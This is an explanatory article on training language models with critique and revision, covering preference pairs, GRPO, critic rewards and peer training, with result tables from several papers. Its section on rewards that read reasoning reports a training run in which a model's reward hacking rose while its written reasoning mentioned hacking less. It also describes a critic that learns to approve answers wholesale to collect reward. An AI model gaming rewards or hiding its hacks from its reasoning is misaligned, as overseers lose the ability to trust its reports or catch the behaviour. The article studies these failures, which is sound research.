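# Critique and revision between AI models, and between models and human reviewers, as a training signal

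## What does it mean to train a model on critique and revision?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of ordinary text, then train it further to give good answers. The second phase needs a signal of what a good answer is. People can write complete answers for the model to copy, which is expensive, or mark the model's answers right or wrong, which is cheap but provides very little information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written feedback, such as a critique, as richer than a score and cheaper than a full demonstration, because a comment can locate an error or name a broken rule without solving the whole problem.

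In the basic loop, a model (the author) drafts an answer, a critic comments on the draft, and the author revises it. The author is also called the actor, generator, proposer or refiner. The critic may be another model, a copy of the author or a person. Many set-ups add a judge, a model or person whose verdict on the answer sets the reward. Peers are models that train alongside one another on the same problems, with none of them fixed as the teacher.

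For example, an author might be asked to solve the school problem 3(x − 2) = 12. Its draft expands the bracket to 3x − 2 = 12 and gets x = 14/3. The critic replies that the 3 has to multiply the 2 as well as the x, and that substituting 14/3 into the original equation makes the left-hand side 8, not 12. The author then writes 3x − 6 = 12, so 3x = 18 and x = 6. The critique explains the error, which the author would have had to find itself if the critic had written only "wrong", but leaves the author to work out the solution instead of stating that x is 6.

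Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, defined these steps as separate tasks that one model can learn. The model answers a question, critiques an answer given the question, and writes a new answer given the question, the earlier answer and the critique. They also included direct refinement, where the model improves an answer without a critique. This is a useful control because a second attempt is sometimes better than the first regardless of the critique.

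### Changing the answer and changing the model

The algebra exchange did not change the author's weights, so if a new conversation opens with 5(x − 1) = 20, the author may well leave out the same multiplication. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language feedback, distinguishes critique at answering time, which improves a single episode, from critique at training time, which changes the weights and so affects every later conversation.

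The difference matters because most users want a good first answer and have no critic available. It is also easy to train a model to use critiques without improving its first answers. Song and colleagues gave an author model a critique after its draft and used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward the draft and the revision together. The revisions improved, but the first answers were mostly no better than after training without critiques, since the model can earn the reward by learning to use a critique. To improve the first answer, training has to transfer something from the exchange to how the model responds when given only the question. There are four main ways to do this.

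### Imitating the revision

The simplest method is to delete the draft and the critique, put the revision directly after the original question, and train the author to reproduce it. This is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to lower −log π(revision | question), where π(revision | question) is the probability the author gives to the revision when given the question. In the algebra case, the training text would be the equation followed by the correct working, as though the author's first attempt had been correct.

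In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method to make an assistant less harmful. They gave a model prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They then asked the same model to criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite it, repeating the cycle with principles drawn at random. Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the last revisions.

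A model trained to imitate revisions also learns their mistakes, so developers often keep only revisions that pass some check. The survey by Tayal and colleagues describes a variant that leaves the critique in the training prompt, so that the author model learns how to turn a comment into a correction. However, a model trained this way may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

### Preference pairs

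Imitation throws the draft away, although the draft is a precise example of what to avoid. A preference pair keeps it. The pair consists of two answers to one prompt with one marked better, and here the revision takes the higher place. The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(revision)/π₀(revision) − log π(draft)/π₀(draft) ] )

where π₀ is the model before this training, all probabilities are conditional on the question, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the revision gains probability relative to the draft.

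Pairs made by revision are useful because the two texts can be nearly identical apart from the fault. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) had GPT-4-turbo revise answers from the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared the resulting pairs with pairs in which the stronger model wrote the better answer from scratch. The answers in the from-scratch pairs shared only about 24% of their combined distinct tokens, while those in the revised pairs were much more similar. *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese corpus of emotional-support conversations, goes further. Its rewriting model was instructed to repair one designated weakness and leave everything else alone. A free rewrite would also change tone, detail and length, and a model trained on the pairs could then learn that longer answers are better.

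None of this guarantees that the revision is better than the original. If the critic had objected to a correct expansion of the bracket and the author had changed it to a wrong one, training on the pair would teach the model the error just as strongly.

### Rewards and group-relative advantages

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target text. The model samples several outputs, each output is given a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A raw score is hard to use because 6 out of 10 may be excellent on one question and poor on another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each output only with others sampled for the same prompt. This takes less compute than earlier practice, which needed a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score.

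Suppose the author writes four revisions and a judge scores them 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6. The squared distances from it are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2, so the standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. (Dividing by the number of outputs to get this average follows *Dr. MAS* (2026), which applies the method to teams of models.) Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives group-relative advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of every token in the best revision and lowers that of every token in the worst, including tokens in any good lines. The two revisions that scored 6 have no direct effect. Two further terms cap the size of each step and penalise drift from a reference model.

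If all the outputs in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Song and colleagues point out that good critiques make this more likely. When each revision has a 95% chance of being correct, about two thirds of groups of eight will be entirely correct, even if the author model still fails the question unaided. In a method they call self-distillation, they instead subtract the drafts' average score from each revision's score. If a quarter of the drafts were right, a correct revision gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. Training applies that weight to the probability of the revision given the question alone, so the model learns to imitate correct revisions and avoid wrong ones.

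A model that has read a critique writes things it would rarely write without one, so its revisions are a biased sample of its unaided answers. Weighting each revision by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it would correct the bias, but this ratio is multiplied across every token and varies widely for long answers. Song and colleagues left out the correction and accepted some bias. In their comparisons, this made training steadier and accuracy higher.

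The critic can be trained with a reward too. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) score a critique by whether the revisions it leads to are better than the draft. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the author model produces five revisions from each critique. A judge compares each revision with the draft twice, with the order swapped to cancel any position bias. A win for the revision counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the critique's utility is the average over the ten verdicts, so seven wins, two ties and a loss give 0.8. Training then moves the critic towards a distribution in which each critique's old probability is multiplied by exp(utility/β) and normalised. With β at 0.5, the multiplier for a critique of utility 0.8 is about 2.2 times that for one of utility 0.4.

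Training on the revisions raised the average utility of a critic built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 75.8% to 84.3% on test prompts. Training the critic instead on a judge's opinion of which critique looked better lowered its utility to 72.9%. This second method improved most of the other base models, but always by less than training on the revisions did. GPT-4 judged which answer was preferable, so these results are weaker evidence than a count of correct answers, though Yu and colleagues also report gains on accuracy benchmarks.

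How useful a critique is also depends on who receives it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore considers whether a particular author takes up the comment and improves the aspect it addresses. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in combined images and text, trains the author and critic in turns, freezing one while it trains the other. The author learns from the critic's scores and comments, and the critic learns from the quality of the author's revisions.

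### Learning the text of the critique

A model can learn to write the critique itself. Given the question and the faulty solution, it learns to produce the comment about the bracket, with the loss −log P(critique | question, answer). *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) begins with this kind of training. The resulting model answers or criticises depending on the prompt, even though this stage included no additional question-answer pairs.

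It is less obvious why predicting a comment should help a model solve problems. Song and colleagues, who add this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning and call it feedback modelling, argue that it helps because rewards provide little signal when success is rare. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs on the order of a thousand attempts before rewards give a reliable direction for improvement, whereas a critique of a failed attempt provides something to learn from at every token. Their proof covers a simplified model early in training, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

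The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the much larger Qwen3-235B as critic. All results below are for first answers, with no critique at test time.

| Task | Before training | Reward only, no critique | Reward only, critique between turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
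| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24 (harder competition problems) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

*The mathematics rows use the training set called DAPO.*

The gains are very large on Knights and Knaves and modest in mathematics, where three percentage points on AIME24 amount to about one question out of thirty. A critique between turns generally doesn't change the accuracy of the first answer, but Binary Matrix is an exception. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques mattered. The table doesn't show how much of that content could have come from a critic no stronger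 than the model that wrote the answer.

### Checkable and uncheckable answers

Every route relies on some assumption about which answer is better, and the safest source for that assumption is a check. A program can compare x = 6 with the known solution, or run code against tests, and the result is a verifiable reward. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) uses GRPO with verifiable rewards to train a model that converts documents into structured text. The report's reason is that the advantages then reflect real task quality, whereas a learned scorer would give only a proxy. However, a check on the final answer gives full marks even when two mistakes in the working cancel out.

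Many tasks have no answer key. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, the task is to summarise the setting of a story. The draft describes a medieval kingdom, the critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft. Most readers would prefer the revision, but there is no single correct summary for a program to check it against, so a person or a model has to judge. This allows judge hacking, in which a model earns approval through features other than correctness, such as length or a confident tone. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model that both generates and judges may amplify its own biases. If copies of one model produce the draft, the critique and the verdict, a shared misconception can affect all three.

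Developers often combine the two kinds of reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-R1's developers used only rule-based rewards to train it to reason, and added rewards from preference models in a later stage that covered helpfulness and safety.

### Origins

Researchers first proposed using criticism in training so that people could train systems whose work they were unable to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two models argue before a human judge, each trained to win, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The debates would take place during training, and a user could later take the model's answer without running one. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on critiques written by people and found that human evaluators spotted about 50% more flaws in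 summaries with a model's help. Large models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries, while small ones showed no improvement. Later that year Bai and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned a model on revisions and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model's comparisons of answers replaced human labels for harmfulness.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in GPT-3.5. Asking the model to review and fix its own work lowered its accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1% on school mathematics problems, and from 66.1% to 28.3% on a test about the colours of objects. Several copies reviewing one another reached 83.2% on the mathematics problems, though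 a majority vote among independent answers reached 81.8%. In all of these experiments, the models' weights were fixed while they answered. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since produced models that verify their reasoning and change their approach as they work.

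## How do written critiques become better reasoning?

A comment on a mistake often comes with a correction, and a model trained on both might learn only from the correction. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, separated the effects of the two in experiments on agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools, clicking through web pages or writing to a customer. Their method, critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning (CAFT), starts from attempts by the model being trained. A stronger model's successful runs rarely include the situations that a weaker model's mistakes create, so imitating those runs gives the weaker model little practice in handling such situations.

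### Critiques of the author's own mistakes

In CAFT, the author attempts every training task 16 times, and a critic then reviews each step. The critic has information that the author lacks, including the reference solution and the success criteria. When a step is wrong, the critic writes a first-person sentence explaining the error, such as "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation", and then writes the action the author should have taken.

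Each flagged step becomes one training example. The input contains everything up to and including the mistake, followed by a fixed message that a coach has flagged the last action. The author model learns to produce the explanation and then the corrected action. It also learns to repeat the steps that the critic approved, at a tenth of the weight. When Zeng and colleagues left out the approved steps, one model's success rate fell from 60.3% to 53.2%, probably because most steps in a run are ordinary and the training no longer covered them. The coach's message appears only in training, so the tests measure how the author model performs without help.

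Four models served as the author, namely Gemma 4 in three sizes (E2B, E4B and 31B, from smallest to largest) and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Gemma 4 31B was always the critic, even for its own attempts. The tasks came from τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written company policy, and from WebShop, in which an agent has to find and buy a product that meets every requirement in a request. The last four columns of the table use the same attempts and annotations, and differ only in what the author saw and learned to write at the flagged steps. The column for the critic's own runs shows the results when the author imitated complete runs by Gemma 4 31B.

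| Task and author | Before training | Critic's own runs | Critique only | Correction, mistake kept | Correction, mistake removed | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 50.4% | 42.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% | 46.6% |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 53.8% | 53.2% | 49.3% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 4B | 47.8% | 53.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
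| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | – | 69.4% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 19.1% | 60.3% | 55.9% | 54.6% | 65.3% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 16.4% | 59.5% | 58.0% | 59.2% | 62.6% |
| WebShop, Nemotron 4B | 24.3% | 15.0% | 54.8% | 37.1% | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | – | 60.4% | 57.9% | 59.6% | 61.0% |

Models that learned only the critique, and never saw the right action for a flagged step, did better than models that learned only the right action. This held in all eight comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points when both kinds of training kept the mistake in view. The full method beat the usual form of correction training, which deletes the mistake, by an average of 8.4 points. Nemotron's 27-point gain on WebShop raises that average, and the other seven gains average 5.6 points. Only 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping requests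 were held out for testing, so a gap of one to three points means little by itself, and the consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence.

Imitating the critic's complete runs gave mixed results. On τ²-Bench, it beat CAFT for two of the three smaller author models, and an equal mixture of both kinds of data did better still for those two, reaching 53.7% and 60.1%. On WebShop, it did very badly. The author models learned to search widely like the stronger model but didn't learn when to stop, so they kept looking at products until they ran out of turns.

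Much of the critiques' value came from the answer key. When Zeng and colleagues withheld it from the critic, the three smaller author models scored 7.5 points lower on average on τ²-Bench, and the smallest dropped from 46.6% to 34.2%. Cutting the critic's instructions to a minimum mattered much less as long as it still had the key. Gemma 4 31B improved by 4.3 and 7.9 points on critiques of its own attempts, but it wrote them with the key, so the result doesn't show that a model can find its own errors unaided. On WebShop, the researchers also told the critic never to mention the target product and to justify each comment from what was on the screen. Otherwise the author model might have learned to cite facts it wouldn't have later.

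A second round, with new attempts and critiques, raised every author model's WebShop score, by 5.3 points on average. On τ²-Bench, it raised the scores of the two small Gemma models and lowered those of the other two. CAFT was also a good starting point for reinforcement learning in the one case tested, Nemotron on τ²-Bench. After 300 steps of GRPO, the model that started from CAFT scored about five points higher on held-out tasks than either the model that started untrained or the one first trained to imitate the critic's runs. The imitation-trained model earned more reward than the untrained one on the training tasks, but that advantage disappeared on new tasks.

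### Learning to criticise an answer

A model can also learn from critiques of mistakes it didn't make. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions, most of them mathematical, from a collection of web material with unreliable answers. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged about 56% of the answers correct. A model with seven billion weights then learned to write the critique when given the question and answer. Song and colleagues added the same kind of loss to reinforcement learning, but here it was the only loss used. At test time the model answered questions without writing critiques.

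To test whether the critiques simply pass on more of GPT-4o's knowledge, Wang and colleagues also trained the same models to imitate 50,000 answers that GPT-4o had written itself, and separately 50,000 answers that it had checked and approved. Averaged over six mathematics tests, models that learned the critiques scored 27.5% for DeepSeek-Math-7B, 48.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 57.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 24.0%, 38.2% and 50.4% for the better of the two alternatives. Critiques can also be longer than answers, which gives a model more tokens to learn from. With shorter critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.2%, still well above 50.4%. CAFT has no equivalent check on length, so some of its advantage over bare corrections could come from the extra sentence in each target.

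The teacher's quality mattered, though less than one might expect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.0% when trained on critiques from the smaller GPT-4o-mini, slightly more than when trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers. Training on critiques of its own answers gave 55.1%, two points less than training on critiques of the answers from the web. A model's own errors may still be more useful for training an agent, since each step changes the situation it faces next, but these mathematics results show no sign of a general advantage.

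The models in that study had no previous training in long reasoning. Models with such training write thousands of words before they answer, stopping to check or reverse steps, and the older critique data can harm them. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* reports that training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the short critiques from the web collection cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.6% to 44.8%, probably because the critiques taught it to reason briefly.

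Its alternative, self-critique fine-tuning, uses critiques of the length the model already writes. The model answers a problem and then criticises its own answer, working through the mathematics again. A program compares the result with the known solution and discards every critique that reaches the wrong conclusion. The model then trains on the remaining critiques, learning both to correct wrong answers and to confirm right ones. The method uses no stronger model, but it still judges critiques by whether they match the answer key.

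As a direct control for extra data, the same models were also trained on an equal number of their own correct answers, filtered against the same answer key. The figures below are average accuracy over four tests, two of them AIME exams.

| Model | Before training | Its own correct answers | Its own correct critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2% | 46.1% | 47.3% |
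| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

Extra practice accounts for about 0.6 of the 3.2 points gained by the 7B model, and 0.5 of the 1.7 gained by the 14B model. The two small models' scores hardly changed. These gains are much smaller than those Wang and colleagues reported, as expected for models that already check their own work and have no better teacher to learn from.

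The paper also claims that the models' reflections became more effective, but its measure is weak. The measure is the share of words signaling reflection, such as "wait", that appear in responses with correct answers. If a correct response contains four of these words and a wrong one contains twelve, the share is 4/16, or 0.25. It would be the same even if all four were idle remarks. The share also tends to rise whenever accuracy rises, whatever the cause.

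In a separate test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a weaker model on such problems, answered the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and got 23.3% right. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then criticised and corrected the answers, but accuracy fell to 20.0% because it fixed one wrong answer and spoiled two correct ones. After self-critique training, it fixed four and spoiled one, which raised accuracy to 33.3%. Yet before any of this training, the same model scored 55.6% when it solved the problems from scratch. Starting from a flawed solution seems to have made it less accurate, and self-critique training removed only part of that effect.

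The paper then adds reinforcement learning. GPT-4o reads the model's reasoning and scores its reflections from 0 to 10, giving at most 2 to a reflection that rejects a correct step or approves a wrong one. Training with this score and a reward for the final answer raised the 7B model's average from 61.7% to 65.1%. Its critiques of the weaker model's answers now brought accuracy to 50.0%.

### Training the critic to judge and to help

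A useful critic must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones and help the author fix the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues rewarded a critic only for the effect of its comments on the revision. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that on mathematics this kind of reward makes a critic's comments more helpful but leaves it poor at judging whether an answer is right, even though the reward seems to cover both skills.

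The researchers kept the author model fixed and tried three rewards for the critic. One was 1 if the revision was correct, and another was the difference in correctness between the revision and the draft. For any given draft, these two rewards differ only by a constant, and both produced an overcautious critic that learned to protect right answers but not to get wrong ones fixed. The 3B author's first answers to school mathematics problems are right about two-thirds of the time, so a critic can earn the first reward on about two-thirds of the problems by approving everything. A critic that correctly flags a wrong answer gets nothing unless the author then solves the problem.

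The last of the three rewards was meant to correct this by giving 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. It made the critic too aggressive, and some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose an objection leads the author to fix a wrong answer half the time and to spoil a right answer half the time. If the draft is right with probability p, the average reward is 0.2p for approving it and 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p) for objecting. Objecting therefore gets the higher reward whenever p is below 5/6, but it improves final accuracy only when p is below 1/2.

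Under all three rewards, the critic's judgement improved on either right answers or wrong ones and deteriorated on the other kind. Critique-RL therefore trains judgement directly. In its first stage the critic earns 1 when its verdict on the draft matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, and the author's revision plays no part. In the second stage the reward is

(1 if the revision is correct) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict on the draft is correct)

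with a penalty for drifting away from the critic that came out of the first stage. The second term and the penalty preserve the judgement while the critic learns to give better advice.

These results use Qwen2.5-7B as the base model for both the author and the critic. The figures are for the revised answer, or for the first answer where there is no critic.

| Critic | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) | AQuA (multiple choice) |
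|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained to imitate sample critiques | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Rewarded for the revision only (CTRL) | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% |

In their abstract, Xi and colleagues report an average gain of 9.0 points over having no critic. The gain over CTRL, an earlier method that also uses reinforcement learning, is 3.9 points, which is a fairer measure of what the two stages add. The critic's judgement improved more than the final answers did. On MATH, 85.2% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 71.4% for CTRL. On AQuA, the model that wrote the answers would have done better to ignore the critic trained by imitation.

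Tests on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B indicate that keeping the verdict in the second stage's reward matters at least as much as training it separately in the first stage. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 47.6%, while dropping the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage lowered it to 47.3%. A second pass through both stages raised accuracy from 48.6% to 51.0%.

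None of this training changed the author model, so it benefits only when the critic is there to help. This can severely limit the gains. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method of Yu and colleagues, which also trains only the critic, to four agent environments. The method raised the average score of a Qwen3-4B author from 7.8 to 20.2, while training the author with GRPO and no critic raised it to 70.6.

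### When the author outgrows its critic

When the model being critiqued is also learning, its mistakes change. Li and colleagues collected failed runs from early, middle and late in training and had Gemini-2.5-pro write a short diagnosis of each. They then plotted the diagnoses so that similar ones were close together. In WebShop and in DeepSearch, where the agent answers questions by searching repeatedly, the failures from each phase formed fairly compact groups, and the groups moved as training went on. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, the phases overlapped more, but the most common failures still shifted. Early runs often failed at the environment's basic commands, and later ones at planning.

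A critic suited to the author model's early failures will keep giving advice that the author no longer needs, and may miss the subtler faults that remain. Li and colleagues call such a critic stale. Their method, ECHO, updates both models together. An external program scores the author's attempt. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the author makes a new attempt using each one. GRPO then raises the probability of the attempts that scored best and of the critiques that led to the best scores.

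The critic's reward is not the plain gain in score. If an attempt scored s₀ and the new one scores s₁, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the critique earns

ln[(1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1)]

The logarithmic reward is 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95, because the last faults in a good attempt are the hardest to find. GRPO weakens this contrast, because the starting score is the same for every critique in a group and cancels out, but the logarithm still changes the relative sizes of the gaps between new scores. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the gap between 0.9 and 1.0 is a quarter as large as the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 under a plain reward, and about 0.63 times as large under the logarithm. Replacing the logarithm with the plain gain lowered the 4B author's score by 3.3 points on WebShop and 4.3 on SciWorld.

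To test for staleness, Li and colleagues froze the critic and left everything else unchanged. These are the scores for the 4B author, with partial credit on WebShop and SciWorld:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author only, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Author with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Author and critic together | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

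On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the frozen critic was worse than no critic. But it appears to have been the untrained starting model, so it may have done badly because it had never learned to criticise, rather than because the author's mistakes changed during training. The WebShop training curve slightly favours the second explanation, since the frozen critic did well at first and fell behind later. A cleaner test would train a critic, freeze it halfway and keep training the author.

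The critiques became more specific during training, according to a separate model that classified them. On WebShop, general advice fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late on, while comments that located a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The author model also became better at acting on critiques. Its new attempts addressed the criticised fault about 75% of the time early on and at least 90% of the time later.

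*ProCrit*, the sarcasm detector, trains its author and critic models in turn because updating both at once can make them adapt to each other in unstable ways. Both first learn from examples written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then trains the critic before the author, so the critic is well matched to the author when the author's turn begins, but the match can still worsen as the author changes. Other methods go further and fit a critic to one particular author.

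ProCrit's critic also has separate rewards for judging drafts and for helping the author. It scores each draft 0, 1 or 2, and its reward is higher when correct drafts get high scores and wrong ones get low scores. Its written feedback earns +1 when the author corrects a wrong answer and −1 when the author abandons a right one. Because the two outcomes have equal weight, the critic has no incentive to challenge an answer that is probably correct. This critic and the one in Critique-RL are rewarded when the author succeeds, unlike critics rewarded for defeating the author.

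ProCrit's author model learns from drafts and revisions together, and practice at revising seems to improve the drafts. When training ignored revisions, unaided drafts had F1 scores of 80.5 and 75.5 on two sets of Twitter posts. When drafts and revisions had equal weight, the scores were 81.1 and 78.4. (F1 balances missed sarcasm against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100.) This is modest evidence that learning to use a critique can improve the first answer. First answers mostly didn't improve when Song and colleagues rewarded the draft and the revision together, and the difference may be that ProCrit also rewards drafts separately.

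### Critique or second attempt?

To test whether revision helps without a critique, *ProCrit* kept the same trained author and varied what happened after the draft. On the first set of posts, the author scored 81.1 without revision, 75.9 when it revised with no outside comment, 81.5 with a critic that had only imitated examples, and 83.1 with the critic trained on the results of revision. On posts from Reddit, which neither the author nor the critic had trained on, revision lowered the score from 84.8 to 83.7, because the author found more of the sarcastic posts but also mislabeled more of the others as sarcastic.

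So a second attempt doesn't explain ProCrit's gains on Twitter posts. The control has a weakness, though, because the author model always had a critique when it was trained to revise, and it might have revised better alone after suitable training. The task also makes it hard to tell whether the explanation in the critique helped. Each post is either sarcastic or not, so a critique that indicates the answer is wrong also reveals the right one, whatever reasons it includes.

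Li and colleagues compared new attempts made with a critique against new attempts made without one, using eight per task in both cases. In the late phase on WebShop, retrying raised the average reward by 0.23 without a critique and by 7.54 with one. On SciWorld, the gains were 0.34 and 3.78. Luck clearly explains only a small part of the improvement with a critique. But the critic had seen the official score and the model retrying without a critique had not, so some of the advantage may come from the score and the rest from the diagnosis.

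Xi and colleagues tested whether critique and revision are a good use of compute. Writing an answer, a critique and a revision takes as much compute as writing three independent answers, so they compared a majority vote over the revised answers from several rounds with a majority vote over three times as many independent answers. On MATH, the revised answers gave better accuracy for the compute used. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the critic, which is only worthwhile if the critic is used many times.

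The best evidence that models learn from the explanation itself comes from CAFT, which compared models that learned only the critique to models that learned only the correction, with the mistake kept. Both received the same warning that the last action was wrong, and neither had a second attempt at test time. They differed only in whether they had learned to state the reason or to produce the right action, and learning the reason worked better in every pairing.

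### Rewards that read the reasoning

Some of these methods reward the author model's written reasoning as well as its answer. GPT-4o's score for reflections does this, as does the score that ProCrit's critic gives each draft. Such rewards can help, since ProCrit's drafts lost 1.2 points without the critic's score. But they risk teaching the model to change its written reasoning without changing its behavior.

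Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google looked at reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

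Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden, presumably from the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. Anyone who read only the first model's reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking less.

Rewarding careful reflection might not have the same effect, but it also puts direct pressure on what the model writes. CAFT avoids the problem on τ²-Bench by telling the critic to judge only the action or message the customer would see and to ignore the author's private reasoning. Critique-RL rewards its critic for correct verdicts and correct revisions, which a program can check. If a grader does read the reasoning, counting words like "wait" would not reveal that a model had learned to reflect only for show. Google found the silent hacks by comparing what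 the model wrote with what its solutions did.

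## Do models that learn from each other's solutions reason better alone?

Many of the critics described so far saw the right answer or an official score before they commented. Peer models attempt the same problems without seeing either, and each solves some that the other gets wrong. If a program can check the answers, one model's correct solutions can be used to train the other. This may improve the answers each model gives alone, or it may only make the two more useful as a team.

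### A hint from the peer that succeeded

*CORE* (Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of small models with a method called collaborative reasoning, or CoRe. Training on each problem has four steps.

1. Each model writes two solutions on its own, and a program checks the final answers.
2. If any solution is correct, the program takes the correct one with the highest reward, removes the lines that state the final answer and cuts the rest to 1,536 tokens. This is the hint.
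3. Each model writes one more solution. It sees the hint only part of the time (the paper gives both 50% and 75%) and otherwise sees just the problem.
4. A model that failed in the first round and succeeds with the hint earns a bonus on top of the usual reward for a correct answer.

Suppose one model gets x = 14/3 for 3(x − 2) = 12 and its peer gets x = 6. The hint would be the peer's working without the marked answer: 3x − 6 = 12, so 3x = 18. The first model would then only have to divide by 3. A hint can therefore reveal most of a short solution. The answer's value may also appear elsewhere in the working, where deleting the marked answer wouldn't remove it.

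A model that always saw a hint could learn to finish other models' solutions without getting better at starting its own. Mishra and colleagues withhold some hints to prevent this. They also give second-round solutions a weight of 0.8 in the update, so unaided attempts count for more.

Correctness is the largest part of the reward. Smaller terms favour correct solutions to problems that few attempts solve, and solutions that differ from the model's other attempts and from its peer's. To measure these differences, the program compares the solutions' overall meaning and the operations they use, such as substitution or splitting into cases. The diversity terms are meant to reduce correlated errors, the mistakes that both models make on the same problems. If neither model solves a problem in the first round, there is no hint to give.

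### How much a second model can add

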